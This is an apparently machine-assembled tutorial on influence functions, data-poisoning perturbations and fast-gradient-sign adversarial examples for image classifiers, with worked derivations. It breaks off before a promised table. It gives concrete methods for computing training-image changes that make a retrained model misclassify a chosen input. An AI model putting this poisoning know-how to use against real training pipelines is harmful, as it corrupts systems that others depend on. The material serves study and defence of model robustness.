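# Influence-Based Perturbation Directions, Adversarial Examples and Decision Boundaries

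## Background: classifiers, decision boundaries and influence

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Training fits this function to labelled examples, so each prediction depends on those examples as well as on the input. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s, estimate how a fitted model would change if its data changed slightly. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the technique to modern image classifiers. They derived a gradient that gives the direction in which a small shift of one training image, followed by retraining, most increases the error on a chosen test image. This gradient is the perturbation influence of the training image. It is relevant to the security of training data and to how a classifier's decision boundary depends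 on individual examples.

### A classifier for two digits

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the task of telling 3s from 7s as its simplest case. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image $x$ is a list of 784 pixel values between 0 (no ink) and 1 (full ink). A training point $z = (x, y)$ pairs an image with its label, which is $y = +1$ for a 3 and $y = -1$ for a 7.

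Logistic regression, one of the plainest classifiers, multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = w^\top x + b.$$

The model's parameters $\theta$ are the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The model assigns "3" the probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is above one half when $s$ is positive. A model with more than two classes computes a class score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The two-digit model fits this pattern if class 3 has the score $s/2$ and class 7 has the score $-s/2$.

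The loss measures how badly the model does on one point. For logistic regression it is

$$L(z, \theta) = \log\left(1 + e^{-y\,s(x)}\right).$$

An image with $s = 0$, on which the model is undecided, has a loss of about 0.69. If the score is 3 in the right direction the loss falls to about 0.05, and if it is 3 in the wrong direction the loss rises to about 3.05. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ training points as small as possible. This average is the empirical risk $R(\theta)$, and the parameters that minimise it are the empirical risk minimiser:

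$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta R(\theta), \qquad R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta).$$

The gradient of the risk is zero at $\hat\theta$, so the Hessian describes how steeply the risk climbs as the parameters move away from the minimum. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters, $H = \nabla^2_\theta R(\hat\theta)$. A small move in a direction of large curvature raises the training loss sharply.

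Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that the risk is strictly convex with a positive definite Hessian, meaning that the risk curves upward in every direction and $H$ has an inverse. This assumption fails in the digit task if a corner pixel is blank in every training image, because that pixel's weight can then take any value without changing the training loss, so the risk is flat in that direction. A regularisation term, a small penalty on large weights, adds the missing curvature. Koh and Liang count any such term as part of $L$.

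The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores are equal. For the digit classifier this is the set where $w^\top x + b = 0$, a flat surface in the 784-dimensional space of images, with the 3s (as the model sees it) on one side and the 7s on the other. The margin of an image is its distance to this surface, which for a linear score is

$$\frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert_2}.$$

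A neural network's boundary usually bends, and no comparable formula gives the margin exactly.

### Changing the test image or changing the training data

Suppose a model correctly labels a test image as a 7, and someone wants the model to label it as a 3. They can keep the model fixed and alter the test image until it crosses the decision boundary, or they can alter a training image and retrain the model so that the boundary moves past the unchanged test image. People confuse these methods because both produce the same wrong label and both use gradients with respect to pixels.

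Perturbation influence belongs to the second procedure. Its direction applies to a training image and includes the effect of retraining. It does not measure the effect of changing a test image, so it does not directly produce an ordinary adversarial example. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) distinguishes evasion, in which the attacker alters test inputs, from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training sample.

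Koh and Liang called their altered training images "adversarial training examples". This term is easy to confuse with "adversarial training", which normally means a defence in which developers train a model on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool. A less ambiguous name is "poisoned training example", meaning a training input changed so that the model trained on it gets a chosen test input wrong.

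### Adversarial examples and the sign-gradient method

An adversarial example is a test input that someone has changed slightly so that a fixed model misclassifies it. Szegedy and colleagues found that neural networks are vulnerable to such inputs, but their search used a computationally intensive constrained optimisation. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step.

Their method starts from the test-input gradient $\nabla_x L$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the test image with the parameters held fixed. If $\eta$ is a small change to the image, the loss changes by approximately $\eta^\top \nabla_x L$. Now allow each pixel to change by at most $\varepsilon$. The sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, so the adversarial image is

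$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y, \theta)\right).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient, which the usual software for training networks already computes, and no retraining.

For the digit classifier, the formula is exact. The gradient with respect to the image is a positive or negative multiple of $w$, depending on the label, so the worst change adds or subtracts $\varepsilon$ at each pixel according to the sign of its weight. This moves the score by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose the weights have an average absolute value of 0.1. Changing one pixel by 0.25 would then typically move the score by 0.025, while changing all 784 pixels by that amount would move it by 19.6. The effects add up because they all move the score in the same direction, so the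 total grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes by the same amount.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model on 3s and 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images altered with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. A correctly classified image changes class when $\varepsilon$ exceeds $|s(x)| / \lVert w \rVert_1$, which is its distance to the boundary, measured by the largest change to any single pixel. Nearly all the images therefore lay within 0.25 of the boundary by this measure, or already on the wrong side of it, even though the classifier was highly accurate on ordinary images.

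A change of 0.25 per pixel is visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues defended it because MNIST pixels are close to binary, so people can still read the digits easily. They used far smaller changes on photographs. With $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, they changed how GoogLeNet, a large image network, classified a picture that looked the same to people. The method also worked on a maxout network, a type of neural network built from piecewise linear units. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on all ten digits, this network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

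The direction of a perturbation matters much more than its size. Random noise pushes the score up at some pixels and down at others, and the effects largely cancel. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on randomly perturbed images, with each pixel shifted by plus or minus $\varepsilon$, the error on sign-gradient examples was still 86.2%. Training on sign-gradient examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

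It is less clear why a one-step linear calculation works so well on a nonlinear network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave almost linearly around a typical input, and that this is the main cause of the vulnerability. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption by computing where a network is exactly linear along a line through input space. The line from an image to its sign-gradient counterpart crossed many separate linear pieces, more than lines in random directions did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one linear function describes the whole neighbourhood. However, it does not change the method's success rates, and the number of pieces does not show how much the slope differs from one piece to the next.

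### Upweighting influence

The second procedure, changing the data and training again, has an older literature. Cook (1977) proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit, the standard way of fitting a line or plane to data, in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*. Cook and Weisberg (1980) warned in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* that a handful of cases can dominate such a fit, so that the model reflects the peculiarities of those cases more than any general relationship. Their worked example came from cloud-seeding experiments in Florida and, by Koh and Liang's account, had 24 observations.

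For general losses, Koh and Liang took the central formula from Cook and Weisberg (1982), *Residuals and Influence in Regression*. Give one training point $z$ a little extra weight $\omega$ in the training objective, and let $\hat\theta_\omega$ be the parameters that minimise $R(\theta) + \omega L(z, \theta)$. The gradient of this new objective must be zero at its minimum:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\omega) + \omega \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta_\omega) = 0.$$

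Write $\Delta = \hat\theta_\omega - \hat\theta$ for the change in the parameters. When $\omega$ is small, $\Delta$ is small too, and the first term is approximately $H\Delta$, because $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero. In the second term one can evaluate the gradient at the old parameters, since the correction is a product of two small quantities. What is left is $H\Delta \approx -\omega \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$. Solving for $\Delta$ and dividing by $\omega$ gives the upweighting influence on the parameters:

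$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{up,params}}(z) = \left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\omega}{d\omega}\right|_{\omega=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The gradient on the right is the gradient of the loss on $z$. Moving the parameters against it lowers that loss fastest, and it is close to zero for a point that the model already fits well. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other training points. The old parameters minimized the average loss over the whole training set, so any move away from them raises that average. The parameters stop moving where a further step would raise the average loss by as much as it would lower the extra weighted loss on $z$. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points.

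Suppose a model has two parameters, the training loss has a curvature of 4 along the first and 0.04 along the second, and the gradient of one training point's loss is 1 in each. Per unit of weight added to that point, the first parameter moves by $-0.25$ and the second by $-25$. The second moves further because the rest of the data barely constrains it. In the digit task, such a weakly constrained direction might correspond to a part of the image where few people put any ink. A single training image with a stray stroke there can shift the associated parameters a long way while barely worsening the fit to the other images.

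Koh and Liang tested the effect of omitting the inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, from the influence calculation, using a logistic regression that separates 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the inner product of any two images is also non-negative. Without $H^{-1}$, every training 7 therefore counts as helpful for a test 7 and every training 1 as harmful. With $H^{-1}$ included, many of the harmful training images were 7s. One was so unlike the test image that including it in training lowered the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Similarity between images is a poor guide to influence because it ignores how the rest of the training set affects the fit.

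The chain rule carries the result from the parameters to the loss on a test point:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{up,loss}}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

A negative value means extra weight on $z$ would lower the test loss, so $z$ helps with that prediction, while a positive value means $z$ hurts it. Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\omega = -1/n$, so the predicted change in test loss is $-\frac{1}{n}\mathcal{I}_{\text{up,loss}}$.

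The influence formula uses a rate of change to estimate the effect of removing a training point, which is a finite step, so some error is unavoidable. For example, the mean $\hat\theta$ of a set of numbers minimises the average of the losses $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, for which the Hessian is 1 and the upweighting influence of a number $z$ is $z - \hat\theta$. Take ten numbers with a mean of 5, one of which is 14. The formula predicts that dropping the 14 changes the mean by $-0.9$, but the true change is $-1$, an error of 10%. With a thousand numbers, the error would be about 0.1%.

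Computing the inverse Hessian directly is infeasible for large models. Even a logistic regression that classifies ten digits has 7,840 parameters, and its Hessian has more than 61 million entries. Koh and Liang avoid forming the matrix by solving for the vector $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)$ once for each test point. This requires only products of the Hessian with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Computing each training point's influence on that test point then takes one more gradient and a dot product.

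Neural networks depart further from the assumptions because their training loss is not convex and training often stops before reaching a minimum. The Hessian may therefore have negative or near-zero eigenvalues. Zhao warns that the linear estimate can fail when retraining would move the parameters far from $\hat\theta$, and that influence functions do not certify a model as robust. He still considers them a useful diagnostic for finding the training examples behind an error.

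Upweighting a training image changes how much it counts, but not its pixels. Changing the pixels is equivalent to moving weight from the original image to an edited copy, so perturbation influence follows from the difference between the effects of upweighting each image.

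## A four-point classifier: deriving the perturbation direction

A model with two parameters and four training points is small enough to retrain by hand, so each step of the derivation can be compared with the true answer. Let the training inputs be the numbers $-2$, $-1$, $1$ and $2$, with labels $-1$, $-1$, $1$ and $1$. The classifier computes a score $f(x) = wx + b$ and predicts the class $+1$ when the score is positive. The loss on a point is half the squared error:

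$$L(z, \theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(wx + b - y)^2.$$

Squared error is an odd choice for a classifier, since it penalises a score of 3 on a point labelled 1 even though the prediction is right. However, it reduces training to fitting a straight line by least squares, which has an exact solution.

The best line has $w = 0.6$ and $b = 0$. At the input 1 its score is 0.6, which is 0.4 below the label, and at the input 2 its score is 1.2, which is 0.2 above. The left side mirrors the right. The Hessian is

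$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where 2.5 is the average squared input and the zeros appear because the inputs average to zero.

Take a test point at 0.2 with label 1. Its score is 0.12, so the model narrowly classifies it correctly, and the loss is 0.3872. Suppose we move the training point at 1 to $1 + d$, keep its label, and refit the line. We want to find how the test loss changes.

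### The replacement estimate

For a general model, write $z = (x, y)$ for the training point and $z_\delta = (x + \delta, y)$ for the shifted version. Koh and Liang do not swap one for the other in a single step. They move a small amount of weight $\omega$ from $z$ to $z_\delta$ and consider the parameters

$$\hat\theta_{\omega,\delta} = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \omega L(z_\delta, \theta) - \omega L(z, \theta).$$

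Each training point has weight $1/n$ in the average $R$. Setting $\omega = 0$ gives the original model. At $\omega = 1/n$, the shifted point has fully replaced the original point. In between, the training set contains both points, each with part of the weight.

The gradient of the objective is zero at its minimum:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_{\omega,\delta}) + \omega\left[\nabla_\theta L(z_\delta, \hat\theta_{\omega,\delta}) - \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta_{\omega,\delta})\right] = 0.$$

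Differentiate this condition with respect to $\omega$ and set $\omega = 0$. The first term changes only because the parameters move, so it contributes $H$ times their rate of change. The second term contributes the bracket, evaluated at the old parameters. Write $D_\delta$ for this value, which is the training gradient at the shifted point minus the training gradient at the original. Solving for the rate of change gives

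$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_{\omega,\delta}}{d\omega}\right|_{\omega=0} = -H^{-1} D_\delta.$$

This is the upweighting influence of the shifted point minus that of the original. Multiplying by $1/n$, the weight that a full swap moves, gives the replacement estimate:

$$\hat\theta_\delta - \hat\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} D_\delta,$$

where $\hat\theta_\delta$ stands for the parameters after retraining with $z_\delta$ in place of $z$. At least one version of Koh and Liang's paper has $-1/n$ in front of the difference of influences at this point. That is a slip, since their next formula requires a plus. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, a study of attacks on training data, repeat the derivation with the correct sign.

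The replacement estimate is linear in the weight moved, but $\delta$ can be any size. Koh and Liang point out that the estimate therefore also applies to discrete changes, such as a different word or label. Even though a word can't change gradually, weight can move gradually from a sentence with the original word to one with its replacement.

In the four-point example, write $r = wx + b - y$ for the error on a training point. The gradient of the loss with respect to $(w, b)$ is $(rx, r)$, which is $(-0.4, -0.4)$ for the point at 1. After the shift the error is $-0.4 + 0.6d$, and the gradient becomes

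$$(-0.4 + 0.2d + 0.6d^2,\; -0.4 + 0.6d).$$

Subtracting the old gradient and multiplying by $-\frac{1}{4}H^{-1}$ gives the predicted change in the line:

$$\Delta w \approx -0.02d - 0.06d^2, \qquad \Delta b \approx -0.15d.$$

### The gradient estimate

The second approximation applies only when the input is continuous and the shift is small. The difference between the two training gradients is then approximately linear in $\delta$:

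$$D_\delta \approx \left[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)\right]\delta.$$

The matrix in brackets has one row for each parameter and one column for each input value. Each entry is the rate at which the training point's gradient for one parameter changes as one pixel changes. Substituting this into the replacement estimate gives the gradient estimate of the new parameters:

$$\hat\theta_\delta - \hat\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\left[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)\right]\delta.$$

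For the line, the matrix is a single column, $(r + wx,\; w)$, which equals $(0.2, 0.6)$ at the point being shifted. The predicted change in $(w, b)$ is therefore $(-0.02, -0.15)d$. This matches the replacement estimate once the $d^2$ term is dropped from the latter.

A least-squares line with an intercept passes through the average of the data. Moving one of the four points to the right by $d$ moves the average input to $d/4$ and leaves the average label at 0, so the line now crosses zero at $d/4$, the new decision boundary. Because the slope is about 0.6, the line's height at input 0, which is $b$, falls by about $0.15d$.

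The slope changes much less because two effects nearly cancel. The line passes below the point at 1, so that point pulls the slope upward. Moving the point outward gives it more leverage over the slope, which is the $r = -0.4$ term in the first entry. But the line is higher further out, so the gap between the line and the label shrinks and the pull weakens. This is the $wx = 0.6$ term. The second effect is slightly larger, so the slope falls.

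### From the parameters to the test loss

The test point's error is $-0.88$, so the gradient of its loss with respect to $(w, b)$ is $(-0.176, -0.88)$. By the chain rule, the test loss changes per unit of $d$ at a rate of

$$(-0.176)(-0.02) + (-0.88)(-0.15) = 0.1355.$$

Moving the training point to the right therefore raises the test loss, and almost all of the increase comes from the drop in $b$. For a general model the same calculation gives the perturbation influence:

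$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{pert,loss}}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\frac{1}{n}\, M^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta),$$

where $M = \nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$ is the matrix in the gradient estimate.

The result has one number for each input value. For a handwritten digit, that is 784 numbers, which we can display as an image.

Koh and Liang give this formula twice. Their equation 5, which defines perturbation influence, omits the factor $1/n$, while their section on computation includes it. The factor belongs in the definition because they define the quantity as the gradient of the test loss after $z_\delta$ replaces $z$, and a full replacement moves a weight of $1/n$. Omitting it does not change the direction, so an attack that follows only the direction is unaffected, but it inflates the predicted size of the effect. In the four-point example the rate would be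 0.5421, four times too large, and with 55,000 training images it would be 55,000 times too large.

The table compares the perturbation influences of the other three training points with each point's upweighting influence on the same test loss.

| Training point | Error $r$ | Upweighting influence | Perturbation influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = -2$, label $-1$ | $-0.2$ | $-0.148$ | 0.107 |
| $x = -1$, label $-1$ | 0.4 | 0.324 | 0.128 |
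| $x = 1$, label 1 | $-0.4$ | $-0.380$ | 0.136 |
| $x = 2$, label 1 | 0.2 | 0.204 | 0.157 |

The two measures rank the points differently. The point at 1 has the largest upweighting influence in absolute terms, but shifting the point at 2 has the most effect. Upweighting influence is proportional to the error on the training point, so a perfectly fitted point would have none. Shifting that point would still move the line, because the shift creates an error. Under squared loss, at least, a point with almost no upweighting influence can still be a good target for an attacker who can move it.

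The last column also provides a check on the arithmetic. Its entries add up to 0.528, the effect on the test loss of moving all four training points to the right together. This shifts the whole line to the right without changing its shape, which has the same effect on the test loss as moving the test point to the left instead. The test-input gradient is $rw = -0.88 \times 0.6 = -0.528$, so moving the test point left raises the loss at the same rate, 0.528.

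### Why the derivative is exact at zero shift

The derivation used two approximations, one in the weight and one in the shift. Neither leaves any error in the derivative at $\delta = 0$. To see why, set $\omega = 1/n$ from the start, so that the shifted point has fully replaced the original. The retrained parameters satisfy

$$\nabla R(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\left[\nabla_\theta L(z_\delta, \theta) - \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)\right] = 0.$$

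When $\delta = 0$ the bracket is zero for every $\theta$, because the two points are identical. The objective is then the original one, with the original Hessian. Differentiating with respect to $\delta$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\delta}{d\delta} + \frac{1}{n}\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta) = 0,$$

which is the gradient estimate again. Nothing in this argument requires $1/n$ to be small, and the result holds for four training points as well as for a million.

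Removing a point is different because it immediately changes the curvature of the objective. This is why the influence formula was off by 10% in predicting the effect of dropping the number 14 from a set of ten. If the 14 moves by $\delta$ instead, the mean changes by exactly $\delta/10$, as the gradient estimate predicts.

We can differentiate the condition only if the retrained parameters vary smoothly with $\delta$. When the loss is smooth enough and $H$ is invertible, the implicit function theorem guarantees that each small shift has exactly one solution near $\hat\theta$, and that this solution varies smoothly with $\delta$. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) applies the same theorem to changes in the weights of training points, and notes that the resulting influence is local to the starting parameters.

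Strict convexity also guarantees that this nearby solution is the only minimum, so retraining from any starting point will find it. A neural network's loss has many minima. The derivative describes how one of them moves, but retraining from scratch may reach a different one. A loss with kinks, such as the hinge loss in a support vector machine, can also fail the smoothness condition.

The least-squares line has a formula for the retrained parameters at any shift, so the claim can be tested directly:

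$$w(d) = \frac{6 + d}{10 + 2d + 0.75d^2}, \qquad b(d) = -\frac{d}{4}\,w(d).$$

At $d = 0.1$ the test loss rises by 0.01369, compared with a gradient estimate of 0.01355 and a replacement estimate of 0.01366. When $d$ is reduced to 0.01, the error of the gradient estimate falls nearly a hundredfold, from about 0.00014 to about 0.0000015, as it should if the derivative is right.

The replacement estimate is closer at $d = 0.1$ because it keeps the $d^2$ term from the training gradient. It is still not exact because it uses the Hessian of the old data, even though moving an input changes the curvature, and because it treats the test loss as linear in the parameters. It is not guaranteed to be more accurate than the gradient estimate in general, and the two can differ considerably when the jump is large.

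### Computing the direction for a large model

The four-point Hessian is easy to invert by hand. But for a model with $p$ parameters and $n$ training points, Koh and Liang count on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations to form and invert the Hessian, so they solve for one vector per test point instead. For a network with ten million parameters that takes 224 by 224 pixel colour photographs as input, the matrix $\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L$ has about 1.5 trillion entries, which is too many to write out.

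The same vector removes the need to form this second matrix. Koh and Liang call the vector $s_{\text{test}}$:

$$s_{\text{test}} = H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta).$$

To get the perturbation influence, take the inner product of $s_{\text{test}}$ with the training point's gradient and differentiate it with respect to the training input, holding $s_{\text{test}}$ fixed:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{pert,loss}}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_x \left[ s_{\text{test}} \cdot \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta) \right].$$

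The inner product is a single number, so the software that computes gradients for training can differentiate it with respect to all the pixels at once.

In the four-point example $s_{\text{test}} = (-0.0704, -0.88)$. For a training input $x$ with label 1, the inner product is

$$-0.0704\,(0.6x^2 - x) - 0.88\,(0.6x - 1).$$

Its derivative at $x = 1$ is $-0.5421$, and multiplying by $-\frac{1}{4}$ gives 0.1355 again.

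Rosser and colleagues use the same inner product but replace the test loss with any differentiable function of the parameters, such as the log-probability of a class that the attacker wants the model to predict. This changes only the gradient that goes into $s_{\text{test}}$.

The expensive part is finding $s_{\text{test}}$, which requires solving $H s = \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)$ without access to $H$. What one can compute is a Hessian-vector product, the result of multiplying $H$ by a chosen vector $v$. This is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along $v$:

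$$Hv = \nabla_\theta \left( \nabla_\theta R(\theta) \cdot v \right).$$

For a single training point, Pearlmutter's 1994 algorithm computes the product of the loss Hessian and a vector $v$ in time typically proportional to $p$. The calculation is even simpler in the four-point example, where the Hessian of one training point's loss is $uu^\top$ with $u = (x, 1)$. Multiplying it by $v$ means taking the dot product $u \cdot v$ and scaling $u$ by the result.

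Koh and Liang describe two ways of getting from these products to $s_{\text{test}}$. The method of conjugate gradients treats the problem as a minimisation. The function

$$\tfrac{1}{2}s^\top H s - s^\top \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)$$

has its minimum exactly at $s_{\text{test}}$, and each step towards that minimum needs one product with the full Hessian, at a cost proportional to $np$. An exact answer takes at most $p$ steps, though far fewer usually give a good approximation. Starting from zero, the four-point example reaches $(-0.166, -0.832)$ after one step and the exact answer after two.

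Each of those steps goes through the whole training set, which is slow when the set is large. The second method uses one randomly chosen training point per step. It comes from Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, who developed it to speed up training. It rests on a matrix version of the geometric series:

$$H^{-1} = I + (I - H) + (I - H)^2 + \dots$$

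To apply the series to a vector $g$, start with $v_0 = g$ and repeat

$$v_j = g + (I - H_j)\,v_{j-1},$$

where $H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss on the training point drawn at step $j$. Its average over all the points is $H$, so the expected result approaches $H^{-1}g$ as the number of steps grows. A single run is noisy, and Koh and Liang average several.

The method requires that no single training point's Hessian has a curvature above 1, but the points at $-2$ and $2$ have a curvature of 5 in one direction. With the average Hessian, the first parameter's term would be multiplied by $1 - 2.5 = -1.5$ at every step and grow without limit. Dividing the loss by 5 fixes this without changing the fitted line. The average Hessian's two curvatures become 0.5 and 0.2, so the expected error is multiplied at each step by 0.5 for the first parameter and 0.8 for the second. After ten steps, the first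 component is within 0.05% of its final value, while the second is still about 9% short.

The directions with the least curvature always converge last. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound in which the number of terms grows slightly faster than the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. In large networks this ratio is often enormous.

With $r$ runs of $t$ steps each, computing $s_{\text{test}}$ takes time proportional to $rtp$, and computing influences for all $n$ training points adds time proportional to $np$. On the ten-digit task, Koh and Liang used ten runs of 5,000 steps. That is 50,000 draws from 55,000 images, so the calculation left out some images. Even a single run identified the most influential training points, though its estimates were noisier. For a version that draws a batch of $b$ points at each step, *Revisiting Data Attribution for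 Influence Functions* (2025) gives $Jbp$ operations for $J$ steps, with memory proportional to $p$. It adds that accurate results often take thousands of steps.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that cutting off the series after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to every curvature. Adding 0.01 barely changes a curvature of 4 but makes a curvature of 0.001 eleven times as large. A single training point can move the parameters furthest along these weakly constrained, low-curvature directions. In their experiments, predictions of how a model would behave after retraining on part of its data were much worse without these directions.

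Wang and colleagues rescale each step with an approximation of the curvature that takes little compute, so that flat and steep directions converge at similar speeds. The rescaled recursion usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, and one step size worked in all four settings where they compared convergence. The ordinary recursion needed step sizes between 0.01 and 1, depending on the task. On a convolutional image network, with averaging over several trained copies, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes rose from 0.25 with the curvature approximation alone to 0.6 with the rescaled recursion. They measured the effect of leaving out training points, not of shifting them, but perturbation influence depends on the same $s_{\text{test}}$, so an inaccurate estimate of it would also distort the perturbation direction.

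A neural network's Hessian $H$ may have negative curvature in some directions, so researchers commonly replace it with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation whose curvature is never negative. They also add a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction so that the matrix has an inverse. According to *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024), influence computed with the Gauss-Newton matrix approximates the outcome of retraining on a modified objective, and the original training need not have reached a minimum. These changes make the calculation more stable, but it no longer gives the exact derivative of ordinary retraining.

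### Choosing the best step

The perturbation influence $G$ gives the rate at which test loss changes with each pixel of the training image. The predicted rise in test loss from shifting the image by $\delta$ is therefore $G^\top\delta$. Because this estimate is linear in $\delta$, it can grow without bound, so choosing a shift requires a limit on the size of $\delta$.

One option is to limit the overall length of the shift, $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \rho$. The dot product of two vectors of given lengths is largest when they point the same way, so the best shift follows the gradient:

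$$\delta = \rho\,\frac{G}{\lVert G\rVert_2}, \qquad \text{with a predicted rise of } \rho\lVert G\rVert_2.$$

The other option is to limit the change to each pixel to $\varepsilon$. The best shift is then the step of the fast gradient sign method, with $G$ in place of the test-input gradient:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(G), \qquad \text{with a predicted rise of } \varepsilon\lVert G\rVert_1.$$

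With one input value, as in the four-point example, both rules move the training point to the right as far as the limit allows. With many pixels, they can produce very different images. Suppose 49 of the 784 pixels in a digit have the same influence $g$ and the others have almost none. A sign step with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ changes all 784 pixels and has a total length of 0.28, for a predicted rise of about $0.49g$. A gradient step of the same length mostly changes the 49 pixels, by 0.04 each, for a predicted rise of $1.96g$. The predicted rise is four times as large, but so is the change to each of those pixels, which may make it easier to see. Koh and Liang wanted changes that nobody would notice, and they used the sign.

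Both rules assume that $G$ stays constant along the shift, but it changes as the training point moves. In the four-point example, with the line and $s_{\text{test}}$ held fixed, the rate at $1 + d$ is $0.1355 + 0.0211d$. An attacker can take several small steps and differentiate the inner product again at each new position. This follows the slope of the replacement estimate, which still relies on the old parameters and the old Hessian. Koh and Liang also retrained the model after every step. This requires a new training run and a new $s_{\text{test}}$ each time, but every step then starts from a correct derivative when the conditions for exactness hold.

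## Logistic regression: what the direction says about adversarial examples and the boundary

The four-point classifier has a single input value, so its training points can only move left or right. An image can move in hundreds of directions, and perturbation influence gives one of them. For logistic regression, short formulas give both this direction and the direction of an ordinary adversarial example, so we can work out when the two agree.

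### The formula

Use labels of $+1$ and $-1$, as in the digit task, and leave out the offset, so that the score of an image is $\theta \cdot x$. For a training point, let $m = y(\theta \cdot x)$. This is positive when the model classifies the point correctly, and it grows with the model's confidence. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and its gradient with respect to the parameters is

$$\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta) = -\sigma(-m)\,y\,x.$$

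The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label.

Perturbation influence is $-1/n$ times the derivative of $s \cdot \nabla_\theta L$ with respect to the training input, where $s$ is short for $s_{\text{test}}$. Here the inner product is $-y\,\sigma(-m)(x \cdot s)$. The input $x$ appears in it twice, once in $x \cdot s$ and once inside $m$, so the product rule gives two terms:

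$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{pert,loss}} = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\,y\,\sigma(-m)\,s \;-\; \sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\,(x \cdot s)\,\theta\,\Big].$$

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) treats attacks on test inputs and on training data in one framework. Its gradient for poisoning a logistic regression has the same two terms.

During training, each point pulls the parameters along $yx$ with strength $\sigma(-m)$. The term along $s$ comes from changing the direction of this pull, and the term along $\theta$ comes from changing its strength, because a point that moves deeper into its own class becomes easier to classify and pulls less. The $\theta$ term moves a training point that helps the test prediction deeper into its class, and moves one that hurts the prediction the other way, so that it pulls harder. The changes in direction and strength are the same two effects that nearly cancelled in the slope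 of the four-point classifier.

If the model has an offset, the term along $s$ keeps only the components of $s$ for the weights, and the component for the offset is added to $x \cdot s$.

### Comparison with the test-input gradient

Differentiating the test loss with respect to the test image, with the model fixed, gives

$$\nabla_{x_{\text{test}}} L = -y_{\text{test}}\,\sigma(-m_{\text{test}})\,\theta.$$

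This always lies along $\theta$, which is the normal to the decision boundary (the direction perpendicular to it). Perturbation influence also has a component along $\theta$, but the rest of it follows

$$s = -y_{\text{test}}\,\sigma(-m_{\text{test}})\,H^{-1}x_{\text{test}},$$

which is the test image after the inverse Hessian has stretched some directions and shrunk others. There is no general reason for this to point along $\theta$.

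A small example shows how much the two can differ. It has sixteen training points, eight per label, with two coordinates each. The first coordinate is 1 or $-1$ and matches the label three times out of four. The second is 0.1 or $-0.1$, equally often for every combination of label and first coordinate, so it contains no information about the label. The best parameters are $\theta = (\ln 3,\, 0)$, or about $(1.10,\, 0)$. The Hessian is diagonal, with a curvature of 0.1875 for the first parameter and 0.001875 for the second.

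Let the test point be $(1,\, 0.1)$ with label 1, which gives $s = (-1.33,\, -13.3)$. The table compares the test-input gradient with the perturbation influence of two training points at the same position, one with each label.

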